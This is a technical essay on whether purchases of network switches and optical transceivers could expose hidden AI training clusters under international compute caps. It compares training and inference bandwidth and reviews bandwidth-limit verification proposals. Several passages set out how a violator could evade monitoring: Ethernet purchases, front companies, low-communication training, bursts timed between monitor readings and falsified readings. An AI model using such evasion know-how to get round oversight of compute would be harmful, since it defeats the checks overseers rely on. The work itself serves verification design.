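# Optical Transceivers and High-Radix Network Switches as Signs of Large AI Training Clusters

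## The network inside an AI cluster and what its parts might reveal

Optical transceivers and network switches connect the computers in a data center. A transceiver is a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back, and a switch forwards data from one port to another. Developers of large AI models buy both in bulk because they train those models on thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs), which must exchange results throughout training.

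The equipment therefore interests people who design international agreements on AI. Several proposals would cap the computation used in one training run, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If states adopted such a cap, each would want to know whether another was building an undeclared cluster, meaning a group of accelerators that a state or company has not reported as the agreement requires. The builder would try to hide the site and the chips, but it would also have to buy a network, and a verifier might notice the orders.

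### From one accelerator outward

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Very fast links, called the scale-up network, connect them so that they work almost as one machine. According to NVIDIA, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth on this network, counting both directions, and 0.45 through network cards to everything outside the rack. (*Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, in Tom's Hardware, gave an earlier figure of 3.6 for the scale-up links.) Each GPU has nearly seven times as much bandwidth to its neighbors in the rack as to the rest of the cluster.

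Those inner links can run on copper. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Optical Boogeyman*, counted 5,184 copper cables in the GB200 NVL72, an earlier rack of the same size. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that optics would have drawn 20 kilowatts to do the same job. A verifier who watches transceiver sales would therefore miss the heaviest traffic in the cluster, which travels inside a finished product and needs no transceivers.

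The longer links between racks carry data as light, because copper loses too much of the signal over that distance. These links form the back-end, or scale-out, network. Data leaves the accelerator through a network card, whose port sets the available bandwidth, and enters a transceiver. It then crosses a glass fiber to a second transceiver in a switch. This switch, called a "leaf", serves a group of machines, and "spine" switches connect the leaves. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the parts list for the company's reference cluster, specifies a fat-tree, a layered arrangement of switches that can give every machine full bandwidth to every other.

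NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 72 ports for outside links, one per GPU, the same ratio as the older eight-GPU servers. When NVIDIA announced the rack, investors sold shares in optics suppliers because they expected its copper cabling to displace transceivers. Patel and Nishball thought the investors had misread the design, since only a customer who bought a single rack would leave the ports empty. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a blog post by chuanli11 (2026) on the newer rack, counts 144 network cards and 144 ports for the same number of GPUs, which doubles the bandwidth between racks to 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU.

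The back-end network can also extend beyond a single building. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra layer that connects thousands of GPUs across several data centers and regions. The Prometheus cluster will spread tens of thousands of GPUs over several buildings.

The front-end network links servers to storage, users and the internet. In a training cluster it brings in data and carries logs and checkpoints, the saved copies of a half-trained model, according to Meta's *RoCE network distributed AI training at scale* (2024). It needs less capacity than the back-end network. Lockwood's *Meta's H100 clusters* lists eight 400-gigabit cards for the back end in each eight-GPU server and two for the front end. The difference is larger at the connection to the customer's own network. NVIDIA's design guide, *Network Fabrics*, recommends at least 200 gigabits per second for that connection,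 but gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second on the back-end network, or about 3.3 million for the full 4,096 GPUs. The 200 figure is a vendor's minimum, and a company with millions of users would install more, but most of the network capacity in these designs is for traffic between accelerators.

The same guide puts NVIDIA's Spectrum Ethernet switches in the storage and management networks and builds the back-end network on Spectrum-X, a platform from the same product family. An order for switches from this family therefore does not show which of the networks they will serve.

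### InfiniBand, Ethernet and the size of a switch

InfiniBand and Ethernet compete for use in the back-end network. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and NVIDIA is its main supplier. NVIDIA advertises 800 gigabits per second in each direction, very short delays, and adaptive routing, which steers data around congested links. Ethernet is the common standard in offices, clouds and telephone companies. A conventional Ethernet switch drops data when its queues overflow. These losses matter little for web traffic, but they disrupt AI training because thousands of GPUs wait for one another's results.

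Engineers have largely solved the problem of running large training clusters on Ethernet. Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) reports that the company went from clusters of 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 on Ethernet in less than two years, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes an Ethernet network now running in several large training clusters. This makes it harder for a verifier to identify AI clusters from network purchases. Few organizations outside AI and scientific computing buy InfiniBand, so an order for thousands of InfiniBand ports would immediately narrow the list of suspects. A builder who wants to avoid notice can choose Ethernet, which many more organizations buy.

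Radix is the number of ports on a switch. The number of machines that two layers of switches can connect grows with the square of the radix, so using high-radix switches can eliminate a layer and the transceivers that would have connected it. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* says that networks with fewer layers of such switches perform better, tolerate faults better, cost less, and need less power and cabling.

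Port speeds are labelled 400G, 800G and 1.6T, meaning 400 gigabits, 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second. These labels can mislead anyone who counts parts. NVIDIA's design guide splits each GPU's 800 gigabits per second across two 400G links to separate sets of switches. If a switch fails, the training job can continue, with the GPU's network connection at half speed. The split also lets two layers of switches reach twice as many servers. NVIDIA's parts list includes transceivers with two ports in one module. A verifier who mistook modules for links, or 400G links for 800G ones, would be wrong by a factor of two.

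### Supplier information in published proposals

Verification researchers write mainly about limiting the network at sites inspectors already know about, and have given little attention to how network purchases could reveal other sites. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Five of the proposals would restrict bandwidth or delay to control what known chips can do. Only two include financial intelligence, and no category covers purchases of network equipment.

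The closest thing to such a trail is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). They divide the verifier's job into checking declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. The second task includes searching for hidden clusters, for which they give most weight to tracking the custody of chips, to whistleblowers and interviews, and to national intelligence agencies. They list "information from data center suppliers" as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms. Suppliers' public statements and private documents could help expose a hidden site, they write, because a data center has many specialized components besides its AI chips.

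Baker and colleagues call these mechanisms supplementary because each one either covers too little to complete any part of the job or has an obvious workaround. They still see some value in forcing a violator to use the workaround. A state that built a data center under water to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do it, and an employee there might reveal the project. Similarly, a seller's staff might expose a builder who orders switches through a front company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists hardware vendors among the people inspectors could interview.

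*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how customs and bank records could reveal the same purchases. Customs officers could look for a surge of imports that a region's declared facilities do not explain, and banks could flag unusually large orders of specialized hardware. The paper's examples are mostly chips, though it mentions other critical components. It also describes how a violator would respond, using shell companies to confuse the banks and older or locally made chips to avoid customs.

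Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise suggest that financial intelligence could follow purchases of chips and "other data center components". They rate this as highly feasible within a year, on the generous assumption of political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But they prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centers, mainly because the sites may be too small to find. Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, could divide 100,000 GPUs among twenty buildings, each drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A determined state would accept the added cost of, say, 30 percent. They add that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, since more than 80 percent of data center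 power goes to work other than AI and some data centers house classified government networks. AI chips also come from fewer than 20 factories, so they are comparatively easy to track from the start.

The argument about small sites is somewhat weaker against watching the network, because twenty scattered buildings still need switches and transceivers inside each of them, and an invoice for a small building is as easy to read as one for a large building. The argument from precision applies fully, because a switch is a step further from the regulated activity than a chip is, and every ordinary data center buys switches. As for supply, a few firms dominate some of the components, but no one has proposed registering transceivers from the factory as Scher and Thiergart would register chips.

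The better argument for network evidence is that it might reveal chips that chip tracking misses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites would not reliably find these. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100, if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A builder who has smuggled or unregistered chips must still connect them, and may have to buy the parts to do so on the open market.

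### The argument in five premises

For network purchases to expose a training cluster, five things have to be true.

1. Large-scale training needs far more bandwidth between accelerators than other uses do.
2. That bandwidth requires switches and optics in known proportions to the number of accelerators.
3. A builder cannot cheaply do without them.
4. Few other customers buy the same products in the same pattern.
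5. A verifier can see the purchases.

The way training works supports the bandwidth premise. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a machine of 8,000 racks. Each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The racks must then average their gradients, the corrections that each has computed, and this traffic crosses the whole network. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, can stay within a single rack. Scher and Thiergart rely on the same difference when they propose isolating groups of, for example, 128 chips behind links fast enough to carry a model's text but too slow for its gradients. The difference may not last, because it depends on inference continuing to fit inside a rack.

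The remaining premises concern engineering and trade more than the nature of training. NVIDIA racks went from one network card per GPU to two within two generations, so any known ratio of cards to GPUs applies only to a given design. The premise about other customers already looks doubtful for Ethernet.

### Existence, size and purpose

A purchase could help show that a cluster exists, how large it is, or what it is for. Each finding needs different evidence, and a reader could easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

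To infer that a cluster exists, a verifier needs to see an order that no declared site explains and that few innocent customers would place. The inference depends on almost everyone who builds a cluster buying fast links, but the reason accelerators need those links hardly matters.

To estimate a cluster's size, a verifier would divide the number of transceivers by the number that each accelerator requires. That number depends on the cluster's design, which the verifier would have to know. The estimate will be too low if the verifier misses some purchases, and too high if the count includes spare parts or equipment meant for other networks.

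A cluster's purpose is the hardest thing to establish, and the only one for which the argument rests entirely on a difference between training and inference. The two kinds of work have different requirements, but customers don't buy only for the work they do today. Patel and Nishball observed that a buyer may intend a rack for one job and later give it another, which is a reason to fill every port from the beginning. NVIDIA markets its Vera Rubin racks for everything from pretraining to inference. A company that planned only to serve a finished model might therefore order much the same equipment as one that planned to train a new model.

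How much this matters depends on the wording of the agreement. If it bans training runs above some size but doesn't restrict inference, evidence that a large cluster exists is far from enough to show a violation. If it requires owners to declare every large cluster, whatever its use, evidence that one exists and a rough estimate of its size are enough to justify a question to the government concerned, and inspectors can find out its purpose once inside.

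## Bandwidth between accelerators as a mark of training

In a large training run, each copy of the model runs on its own group of accelerators. At every step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same update. Without this averaging, their weights would diverge, and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

Because every parameter has a gradient, each copy of the model must send about as much data as the model contains, and receive about as much, at every training step. Inference needs no such exchange, since one copy can answer a user's question without the others. Only text enters and leaves the group of accelerators running that copy, and it takes up far less data than the gradients.

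A developer could avoid the exchange by training one copy of the model on one group of accelerators, but the run would take far too long. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train its 405-billion-parameter model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Split into groups of 128, with one copy per group, those GPUs would hold about 125 copies. A run that takes them two months would take one group alone more than 20 years.

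The exchange of gradients also affects where builders put the machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster too large for one building. Its designers spread copies of the model across buildings but keep each copy inside one, so the links between buildings carry the gradients exchanged between copies. They chose this layout because that exchange tolerates delay better than the traffic within a copy.

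### The gradient calculation

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, which the paper considers the right order of magnitude, each copy of the model sends and receives a total of about 270 gigabytes per second. For inference, the paper assumes a group of 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which is close to the most that current hardware achieves. At two bytes per token, the group needs 1.4 megabytes per second.

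Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. The inputs are rough, but even if the training figure were ten times too high and the inference figure ten times too low, the ratio would still be close to 2,000.

Divided among 72 GPUs, the training traffic comes to about 30 gigabits per second each, half outgoing and half incoming. A port's rated speed covers one direction, so the figure to compare with it is about 15 gigabits per second. Builders nevertheless install ports rated at 400 or 800 gigabits per second.

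They do so mainly because 15 gigabits per second is an average, and the traffic comes in bursts. *HyGra* (2026), which simulates training networks, describes a repeating cycle in which GPUs exchange gradients directly after each round of computation. In the DeepSeek example, each GPU's share of the gradients is about 19 gigabytes. A link of 15 gigabits per second would take 10 seconds to send it, as long as the computation takes, so a GPU that had to wait for the result would sit idle half the time. A 400-gigabit link would take about 0.4 seconds. Developers can hide some of the delay by sending the first gradients while the GPUs are still computing the rest, but they want the exchange to be short. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, measured peaks more than 60 times the average over intervals as long as 5 milliseconds.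 They were training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that is very small by current standards, so the exact ratio may not apply to larger models.

The network also carries more than gradients. To save memory, developers often spread a model's parameters over many GPUs, each of which must then fetch the parameters it lacks. *Ofan* (2026) treats the overlap between this fetching and the gradient exchange as the main network bottleneck in such training. A copy of a model that fills 128 GPUs spans 16 eight-GPU servers, so its intermediate results cross the back-end network as well. Links also deliver less than their rated speed. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) attributes the shortfall to message size, the number of GPUs taking part, and the time they spend waiting for one another.

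None of this sets a minimum port speed. With 100-gigabit ports, the gradient exchange in the DeepSeek example would take 1.5 seconds, which would lengthen the step by 15 percent at most. The other traffic would add a further delay that depends on how the developer has divided the model. A company paying for thousands of GPUs would probably buy the faster ports, while a state hiding a cluster might accept slower training. The calculation is strong evidence that training needs thousands of times more bandwidth than inference, but much weaker evidence that training needs 400-gigabit ports.

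### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on real hardware. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, connected by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and they averaged the readings over five minutes.

In the training test, the researchers further trained two existing language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter Mixtral, with the parameters spread over all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. In the inference test, Llama 2 70B answered text questions, and traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less than in training. The close match with the DeepSeek calculation is a coincidence, because the models and machines were very different.

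They also tested image and video generation, because Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit low enough to stop training would stop these too. An image generator that received one request every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Video needed less bandwidth because each clip takes so much computation that the bursts are further apart. Both stayed below 1 megabyte per second, the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for this cluster. But a larger group of newer GPUs would generate images much faster and could exceed the limit. They recommend setting limits according to the number of requests and the size of the output.

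The last test simulated an attempt to evade detection. It trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a low-communication method in which each server trains separately and shares its results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. The total data sent between servers fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still appeared as spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, and an alert set at 1 megabyte per second detected them.

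An alert only reports a violation, whereas a hard cap would slow the traffic. At 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to cross the link, so a cap would make the ordinary training run impractical. The low-communication run would transfer its 100 gigabytes in a little over a day. A cap at this level would therefore only delay a cheater training a model this small, and the alert would be the more important safeguard.

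Sarbakysh and Moskvin list many limitations:

- Four GPUs are far from a production cluster, and theirs lacked the fast links that normally connect GPUs within a server.
- The models were small. Llama 2 70B ran on one server, so little besides questions and answers had to cross between the two. Commercial services often spread one copy over many servers.
- They tested no work outside AI, such as weather simulation, and none of the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time.
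- The monitor watched only the main network port and the connections inside each server. Because it took a reading every 15 seconds, a cheater could time short bursts to fall between readings, at least until the total passed a separate limit of 2 gigabytes per hour.
- The monitoring software ran on the machines of the party under inspection, which could easily falsify the readings.

Loading a model for inference also exceeded the limit, since the whole model has to reach the GPUs before inference can start. An inspector could allow for this by permitting rare bursts or by routing the model through a server the inspector trusts. Unlike in training, data moves in only one direction during loading.

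The weaknesses in monitoring are serious for an inspector who wants to rely on the method, but they have little bearing on whether training and inference differ. The main weakness on that question is that each copy of the model ran inference on a single server, so the traffic within a copy did not cross the measured link.

### Bandwidth limits and the "fixed set"

The experiment followed earlier proposals for data centers that inspectors already know about. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues suggested that manufacturers build AI chips into a "fixed set", a pod whose chips communicate freely with one another but hardly at all with anything outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the chips would check for extra members or altered software and stop working if they found either. In an alternative design, each chip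 would have a cryptographic identity and connect to only a limited number of others, and a regulator could change the limit.

Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to the networking equipment so that it could apply to chips already in use. Inspectors would visit and monitor the equipment with cameras, without needing to see the developer's code or data. To show how one might choose a limit, they used the example of Llama 3.1 405B in groups of 128 H100 GPUs, the group size Meta used for most of the training. For training, they assumed two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step. For inference, they scaled up Meta's published speed of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs.

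The table compares their estimate with the one for DeepSeek-R1. It counts traffic in only one direction and assumes that a training copy of DeepSeek-R1 would fill 72 GPUs. A larger group would mean less traffic per GPU.

| | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the group | 72 | 128 |
| Time per training step | 10 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Gradient traffic for the group | 134 gigabytes per second | 131 gigabytes per second |
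| Gradient traffic per GPU | 15 gigabits per second | 8 gigabits per second |
| Inference traffic for the group | 1.4 megabytes per second | 0.085 megabytes per second |
| Training traffic divided by inference traffic | about 90,000 | about 1.5 million |

Scher and Thiergart then considered a harder case, in which a cheater using low-communication methods could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, reducing the training traffic to 13 megabytes per second. They suggested a limit of 0.125 megabytes per second (1 megabit per second), which is just above what inference needs in their example and about 100 times below the cheater's training traffic.

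A cheater could also split one very deep model by layers and give each group a few of them. Only the intermediate results for each token would then pass between groups, and the gap between training and inference would shrink from 1.5 million to over 1,000. Scher and Thiergart calculated that 128 groups joined this way, with links at the limit, could process 12.5 tokens per second. Generous compression might raise that to 1,250, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's run.

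At 1 megabit per second, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that would occasionally allow full speed, for example once every 48 hours. O'Gara and colleagues raise another difficulty: a cheater might need to tamper with only a few devices, which could carry the averaged gradients between pods for the rest.

The two estimates in the table agree closely on training but differ on inference by a factor of about 17. Most of that difference comes from the assumed speed, which was about 300 tokens per second for each GPU in the 2024 estimate and 10,000 in the 2026 one. The newer figure for inference is more than ten times the limit Scher and Thiergart suggested, and slightly more than the 1 megabyte per second Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for their small cluster. Compressing the text would reduce the bandwidth needed,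 and Scher and Thiergart expect less than one bit per token to be enough. Still, anyone who wrote such a limit into an agreement would have to revise it as inference became faster.

### Network speed in legal definitions

Governments and treaty drafters have also used network speed to decide which machines count as one cluster. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any large computing cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce settled on a definition, the rule covered machines in a single data center "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. "Transitively" means two machines count as connected if a chain of links joins them. The order used the same description in a section on foreign customers who rent American computers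 to train models.

The speed test probably excluded few clusters. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and a company that put that many in one data center would almost certainly connect them with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Executive Order 14148 rescinded the rule on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

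The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers far smaller clusters, starting just above the equivalent of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any of three conditions: they are in the same place, their servers have more than 25 gigabits per second of total bandwidth between them, or their owner has networked them to work together. Three eight-GPU servers in one building would therefore qualify whatever their network speed. The threshold is 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The draft also includes a test based on accelerator memory, to prevent training spread over many small groups of chips. The version on the website of If Anyone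 Builds It does not include this test.

Neither speed marks the point where training becomes possible. The 25-gigabit threshold is 25,000 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart thought necessary to prevent training between groups. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) estimates that one low-communication method could keep accelerators computing more than 95 percent of the time with 1 gigabit per second between groups. The thresholds separate data center networks from household connections, which is a reasonable way to decide who must report, but they would be a poor guide to which purchases deserve attention. In the Meta servers that Lockwood described, the two 400-gigabit cards for the front-end network would exceed both thresholds even without the back-end network.

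### Traffic and installed capacity

These calculations and measurements concern data that moves through a network, but a verifier who sees an order for transceivers learns only how much data the network could carry. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cluster, the invoice for a 100-gigabit link would have been the same whether the link was used for training or text inference, although training used about a fifth of its capacity and inference less than a millionth.

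A company that planned only to serve models could save money by buying slower links between its groups of accelerators. If most such companies did so, fast links would be a sign of training. But if buyers fill every port to keep their options open, as Patel and Nishball expect, the links will be fast whether the cluster is used for training or serving.

Even in a cluster that does train models, the installed network can be larger than the training run needs. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on at most 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, each with a 400-gigabit connection. An analyst who estimated the size of the run from the transceivers would have overestimated it by half.

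Anyone who plans a large training run by the usual methods will almost certainly buy fast links, but so may people who never train anything. Slow links are stronger evidence against training than fast links are for it, because a site with only slow links between its groups of accelerators would be a bad place to train a large model by those methods. But an inspector has to be inside the building to confirm that the links are slow, because an owner with no recorded orders for fast links might have bought them under another name.

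## Workloads that blur the line between training and inference

Large AI services move much more than text between their servers, and some developers have trained models over ordinary internet connections. The estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 do not cover these cases, because they are based on the assumptions that a company serving a model sends only text between its groups of accelerators and that a developer training one exchanges every gradient at every step.

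### Serving mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. The model therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM serving software.

The guide's default setup fits the whole model on one server with eight GPUs. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many servers (expert parallelism). *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives two reasons. Each GPU holds only a few experts, so it spends less time reading parameters from memory. Each expert also receives tokens from many users at once, and GPUs work more efficiently on large batches. The drawback is that spreading out the experts creates traffic between servers.

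That traffic is heavy because the model chooses experts separately for every token at every layer, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. The GPU handling a token sends the token's current state to the GPUs that hold the eight chosen experts. Those GPUs process it and return their results, which the first GPU combines before moving on to the next layer.

A rough estimate shows how much bandwidth this takes. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token's state as 7,168 numbers and has 58 layers with experts. If each GPU sends these numbers at one byte each and receives results at two bytes each, one token generates about 10 megabytes of traffic. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's average output as 14,800 tokens per second for each eight-GPU server, or 1,850 per GPU. Each GPU would then send about 150 gigabits per second. In the earlier training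 example for the same model, gradient exchange averaged only 15 gigabits per second.

Expert parallelism therefore needs links between servers that are as fast as those used for training, and companies install them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test in which the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s in 12 servers and generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. *大规模 EP 部署实测*, a set of anonymous notes on the test in Chinese, lists a 400-gigabit network card for each GPU, as in Meta's training cluster.

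But expert traffic stays within a group of GPUs, because each group holds its own copy of the model. According to the Chinese notes, LMSYS used groups of 72 GPUs to generate text, and DeepSeek used groups of 18 servers, or 144 GPUs. DeepSeek's service ran on about 227 servers on average, so one group was less than a tenth of it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin likewise expect the accelerators working on one copy to number in the dozens or low hundreds, in both training and inference. The bandwidth premise therefore fails for traffic between servers in the same group, though it still holds between groups.

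Newer hardware moves some of this traffic off the optical network. A group of 72 GPUs in one NVIDIA rack can communicate over the rack's copper links. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, reports that wide expert parallelism can considerably improve performance per dollar. It also describes tests of the technique on these racks. An operator with eight-GPU servers has to buy transceivers to get the same benefit.

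Fast links between servers make it cheaper to serve a large model, but operators can also do without them. The H20, a chip with much less computing power than the H800 but more memory, comes in servers with four 400-gigabit network cards instead of eight, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), one such server generated 271 tokens per second for a single request to a newer DeepSeek model, against 383.7 on NVIDIA's much more powerful B300. A single-request test is little guide to the cost of serving thousands of users, but it shows that the model can run without fast links between servers.

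### Splitting prompts from answers

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation. It then generates the answer token by token, usually limited by the speed of the GPU's memory. Because the stages suit different settings, many operators run them on separate servers.

While reading the prompt, the model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. The servers that read the prompt must send this cache over the network to the servers that generate the answer. DeepSeek-R1 compresses its cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516. For a 2,000-token prompt, DeepSeek-R1's cache is about 140 megabytes, roughly 35,000 times the size of the prompt.

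In the LMSYS test, each server processed 52,300 input tokens per second. At 70 kilobytes per token, it would have sent about 29 gigabits per second, or just under 4 per GPU. That is about a quarter of the average for gradients in the DeepSeek training example. The Chinese notes list cache transfer as one of the test's three main bottlenecks.

Cache traffic is more likely than expert traffic to cross the whole cluster. An operator can keep this traffic local by pairing each group that reads prompts with one nearby group that generates answers, but the load is easier to balance if any group can send to any other. Some operators also keep caches from earlier requests for reuse, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 stores them in a pool that all its accelerators can reach.

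This kind of serving is hard to reconcile with the proposed bandwidth limits. At 1 megabyte per second, the cache for one 2,000-token prompt would take more than two minutes to move from one group of GPUs to the other. An inspector would have to draw the boundary around both groups, which for a system like the one LMSYS tested means a pod of about 100 GPUs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this kind of serving, and they regard heavier traffic in commercial systems as a major unknown.

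### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely. Most of the GPU time goes into writing solutions, which is ordinary inference.

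The machines that generate solutions need new weights from time to time, but they can work with weights that are two to five updates old, so they don't have to pause until new ones arrive. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes helped train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating solutions did four times as much computation as those updating the weights.

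If a developer trained DeepSeek-R1 this way and sent out new weights every ten minutes, each group of 72 GPUs writing solutions would receive 1.34 terabytes per update, an average of 0.25 gigabits per second per GPU. That is one-sixtieth of the rate in the pretraining example, where the exchange happened every 10 seconds. Like model loading, this traffic flows in one direction, so an inspector who made an exception for loading would have to limit it to infrequent transfers.

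In reinforcement learning, some machines still update the weights and exchange gradients as usual. Only these machines need fast links, and they make up about a fifth of the cluster if the proportions of INTELLECT-2 are typical. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, which the developer must first train or obtain.

### How DiLoCo works

Low-communication methods reduce the traffic of pretraining itself. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it and its later versions. With M groups of accelerators, a round goes as follows:

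1. Every group starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains alone for H ordinary steps. Group m ends with weights θₘ.
3. The groups compare where they started with where they ended and average the differences: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. It uses momentum, so part of each earlier update carries over into the next. All the groups start the next round from the result.

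If H is 100, the groups send each other a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training. But they still send it all at once, so peak traffic is as high as before. Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets groups train without waiting for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, combines them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result.

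In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post on the same work, Douillard (2026) reports that the method cut the bandwidth needed between eight simulated data centers from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained with it averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

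Each of Google's groups is a smaller version of an ordinary cluster and still has fast links inside, because DiLoCo replaces only the fast links between groups. A builder can avoid buying a large back-end network only by making the groups very small, and training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI, citing earlier experiments, estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6.

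Waiting longer between exchanges also reduces model quality. Epoch AI reports only a small loss in the original experiments, with up to 500 steps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a larger loss when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight groups over slow connections. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 with an exchange every 100 steps to 22.7 at 500 steps and 28.2 at 1,000. The share of time spent computing rose from 36 to 85 percent on one of the connections tested, so the builder has to trade quality against speed.

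### The largest runs over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest pretraining run completed over the internet as of March 2026. Volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and a blockchain system checked and paid them. About 17 participants contributed to an average round, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

The participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From every 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept a record of what it had left out and added this to later updates. Compression reduced the data by a factor of 146, on top of the factor of 30 from exchanging updates less often.

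Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes per round and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They give maximum connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. A compressed update for this model takes up about 2 gigabytes, and each participant had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. A speed of 500 *megabytes* per second would fit the reported time, and would mean that the run needed about 4 gigabits per second for each eight-GPU server. Meta's training cluster had 400 gigabits per second for every GPU.

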